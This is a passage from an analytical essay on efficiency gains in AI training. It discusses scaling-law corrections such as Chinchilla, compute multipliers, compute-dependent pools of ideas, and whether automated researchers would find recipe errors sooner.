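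Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study how to split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because similar experiments on large language models would cost too much. Their models had up to a billion parameters and learned first from human games, then by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. When model size is also optimized, a formula fitted to all the runs gives a share that rises from about 20% to 28% as the best size grows from 50 million to 680 million parameters. Within the pretraining budget, the best number of tokens stayed close to the Chinchilla allocation.

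The best split also depends on how developers measure success. The percentages above are for solving a puzzle at the first attempt. If one success in 16 attempts is enough, extra pretraining is often the better use of compute. In an experiment with mathematical text and a billion-parameter language model, longer pretraining made reinforcement learning more effective, as in chess, but the experiment did not compare different splits.

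This case is weaker evidence than repeated text that the supply of corrections is replenished. Shen and colleagues found a new optimum that developers could miss, but they do not show that developers have missed it. There was no published rule to correct, and the paper does not estimate how much compute a typical developer wastes.

Opportunities for such corrections are increasing. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) examines how to divide compute between fresh text and training data derived from it. Other researchers are working out how much compute to use on a large model that teaches a smaller one, or in what proportions to mix text from different sources. Solving any one of these problems may save little compute, but the savings multiply. If ten independent settings were each wrong by a factor of 1.5, and each error wasted as much compute as the same error in model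 size, training would take 1.8 times as much compute as necessary.

Not all of this would count as growth in efficiency. Better advice on repeated text mostly compensates for a shortage of new text, and the resulting model is still worse than one trained on unlimited new text. Reinforcement learning gives models new abilities, so a better split of compute there adds to a real advance.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

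Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who co-wrote Kaplan's paper, describes a much steadier supply of improvements. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, he writes that every frontier AI company regularly discovers "compute multipliers". Most are worth about 1.2×, some about 2×, and a rare few about 10×. He guesses that together they improve efficiency about 4× a year, up from the 1.7× his team estimated in 2020.

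On that scale, the Chinchilla correction was a medium-sized multiplier, of a kind companies find from time to time. If every discovery gave a 1.2× gain, a company would need seven or eight a year to reach 4×.

Byrnes objects that the total probably counts some gains twice. One of his examples concerns a company whose chips run at 60% of capacity. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and use drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. With invented numbers of chips:

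- 10,000 chips at 60% do the work of 6,000 perfect chips.
- 20,000 chips at 40% do the work of 8,000.
- 20,000 chips at 60% do the work of 12,000.

The company has twice the chips and does twice the work, because necessary and difficult engineering kept efficiency constant. But if the company records this engineering as a 1.5× multiplier and an analyst multiplies that by the growth in chips, output appears to have tripled.

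Byrnes also finds the claimed total hard to believe. He reads Amodei as implying an improvement of at least 3,000× over seven years. Excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes can identify only about 10× from changes to the core algorithm since 2018. He admits that he has never trained a large language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders cannot check the list of improvements. Some of the multipliers may also come from better data.

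The double-counting objection seems right for engineering that depends on the hardware, but it doesn't apply to a discovery that reduces the operations needed on the same chips. Amodei's statement is therefore reasonable evidence that companies keep finding improvements of some kind, but weak evidence about recipe corrections, because he doesn't separate them from new methods or faster code.

### Ideas that become available at larger scale

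J. Tillman, writing for Forethought in August 2026, offers a model in which the stock of ideas depends on compute. Each level of compute has its own pool of ideas, which opens when training runs become large enough for those ideas to matter. Researchers gradually use up the pool as more of them get access to that much compute. The usual model has a single pool of improvements, and larger training runs do not change what is in it.

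Larger training runs make good ideas easier to recognise. Tillman imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer until 2026. A well-built one might then beat an LSTM by 1,000×, and even a badly built one might beat it by 100×, so researchers could hardly miss it. A delayed idea is also more valuable when it arrives, because it applies to larger runs. The Chinchilla correction is consistent with this, since it saved little until training runs became large.

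The model supports opposite forecasts for progress if compute stops growing. Progress might slow, because no new pools of ideas would open and much of the past record came from opening them. It might also be faster than the record suggests, because the pool open then could be richer than any before it. In Tillman's example, an acceleration begins when training runs have reached 10³² FLOP, with ideas available that researchers could not have used at 10²⁷ FLOP.

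A small calculation with invented figures shows why past growth rates can't settle the matter. Suppose that growing compute adds 1.5 doublings' worth of ideas each year, and that researchers find a constant share of all the ideas available. Once this process settles down, they find 1.5 doublings a year, which is one every eight months, whatever the share. But the amount left over when compute stops growing is very different:

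| Share of available ideas found each year | Found each year while compute grows | Left when compute stops growing | Gain still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.5 doublings | 1.5 doublings | 2.8× |
| One tenth | 1.5 doublings | 13.5 doublings | about 12,000× |

The two histories look identical, so an analyst would estimate the same r from both. In this model, automated researchers would use up the remaining ideas faster but could not add new ones. In the first case, the acceleration would end almost immediately.

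The nanochat project is some evidence about which row is closer to the truth. If it matches GPT-2 with about 40 times fewer operations, compute efficiency at GPT-2's scale could still double more than five times when OpenAI trained the model in 2019. That suggests researchers move to larger budgets before finding many of the efficiency gains possible at smaller ones, although some of the later ideas and data may exist only because of work on larger models.

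### Why did Kaplan's error last two years?

More than two years passed between Kaplan's paper and Hoffmann's. Byrnes suggests this was because the error mattered little until training runs became huge, and because the experiments that exposed it were expensive.

The first reason explains why nobody noticed the error by accident at small scale. The difference mattered at GPT-3's size, but OpenAI trained only one model that large and had no better-balanced version to compare it with. GPT-3 was also far more capable than earlier models, so its developers probably had little reason to suspect the split between model size and training data.

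*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) bears on the second reason. Barnett estimated the compute behind 36 innovations used to develop Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He puts the experiments for the Chinchilla scaling laws at 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, which is too small to include training the Chinchilla model itself. That is a third of the compute used to train GPT-3, about 2,600 times the compute used in the experiments behind the transformer, and more than his estimate for any earlier innovation on the list.

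But Barnett counts the compute that researchers reported using, and notes that they could often have managed with less. Hoffmann's team certainly could have, since Porian's final experiment, including the search for optimiser settings, took about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 300 times less than Hoffmann's experiments. Eight H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed could do Porian's computation in about 30 hours and Hoffmann's in about a year. In practice Porian's runs would take longer, because small models run inefficiently on such chips.

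So the cost of compute cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike Porian's team, a researcher in 2020 did not know there was a mistake to find. They would have had to doubt a well-regarded result that seemed to be working, and then spend months checking details.

### Would automated researchers find such errors sooner?

Automated researchers would probably find many of these corrections sooner, because several of them needed more labour than compute. Besiroglu's team found the fault in Hoffmann's fit by reading points from a published chart. Lovelace and colleagues traced the 2023 advice on repeated text to its source by refitting public data. A large automated workforce could check every scaling law in this way as soon as it was published, including those that nobody had reason to doubt.

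Barnett's survey suggests that a shortage of chips would allow a good deal of other research too. About half of the 36 innovations he surveyed would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with only eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no training compute, mostly because they run the same calculation more efficiently. But the survey leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so it understates the compute used by the whole process. The compute used to develop new innovations has also grown about 2.5× a year, though some of that growth may only reflect how much compute researchers had available, as Hoffmann's experiments suggest.

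Errors that appear only in large models are harder to find. If there were ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips, each researcher would have a tenth of the compute. A team that could train only models of 59 million parameters would have missed the harm from repeating text. Gundlach and colleagues warn more generally that limits on compute could keep researchers from discovering the ideas that matter most at large scale, including some that make small models worse. Researchers also often make the opposite mistake of trusting ideas that help only small models. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

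That essay argues that automated researchers could in principle get round this bottleneck by finding many small improvements, or a few that work well at the compute already available. It adds that both would probably be hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found such improvements already. That argument is less convincing for recipe corrections. A modest experiment could have exposed Kaplan's error, but it went uncorrected for two years, and the 2023 advice on repeated text stood for three.

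Fixed hardware would also remove the need to extrapolate. Kaplan's team had to extrapolate from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI then used the result to plan a model more than 100 times larger. If budgets stopped growing, developers could try a slightly different split of compute between parameters and text each time they trained a new model. These trials would waste little compute, because a model double or half the best size needs less than a fifth more compute to perform as well. Developers would soon use up the gains from adjusting the split. Further corrections would have to come from methods that change the best settings, as stronger weight decay did for repeated text.
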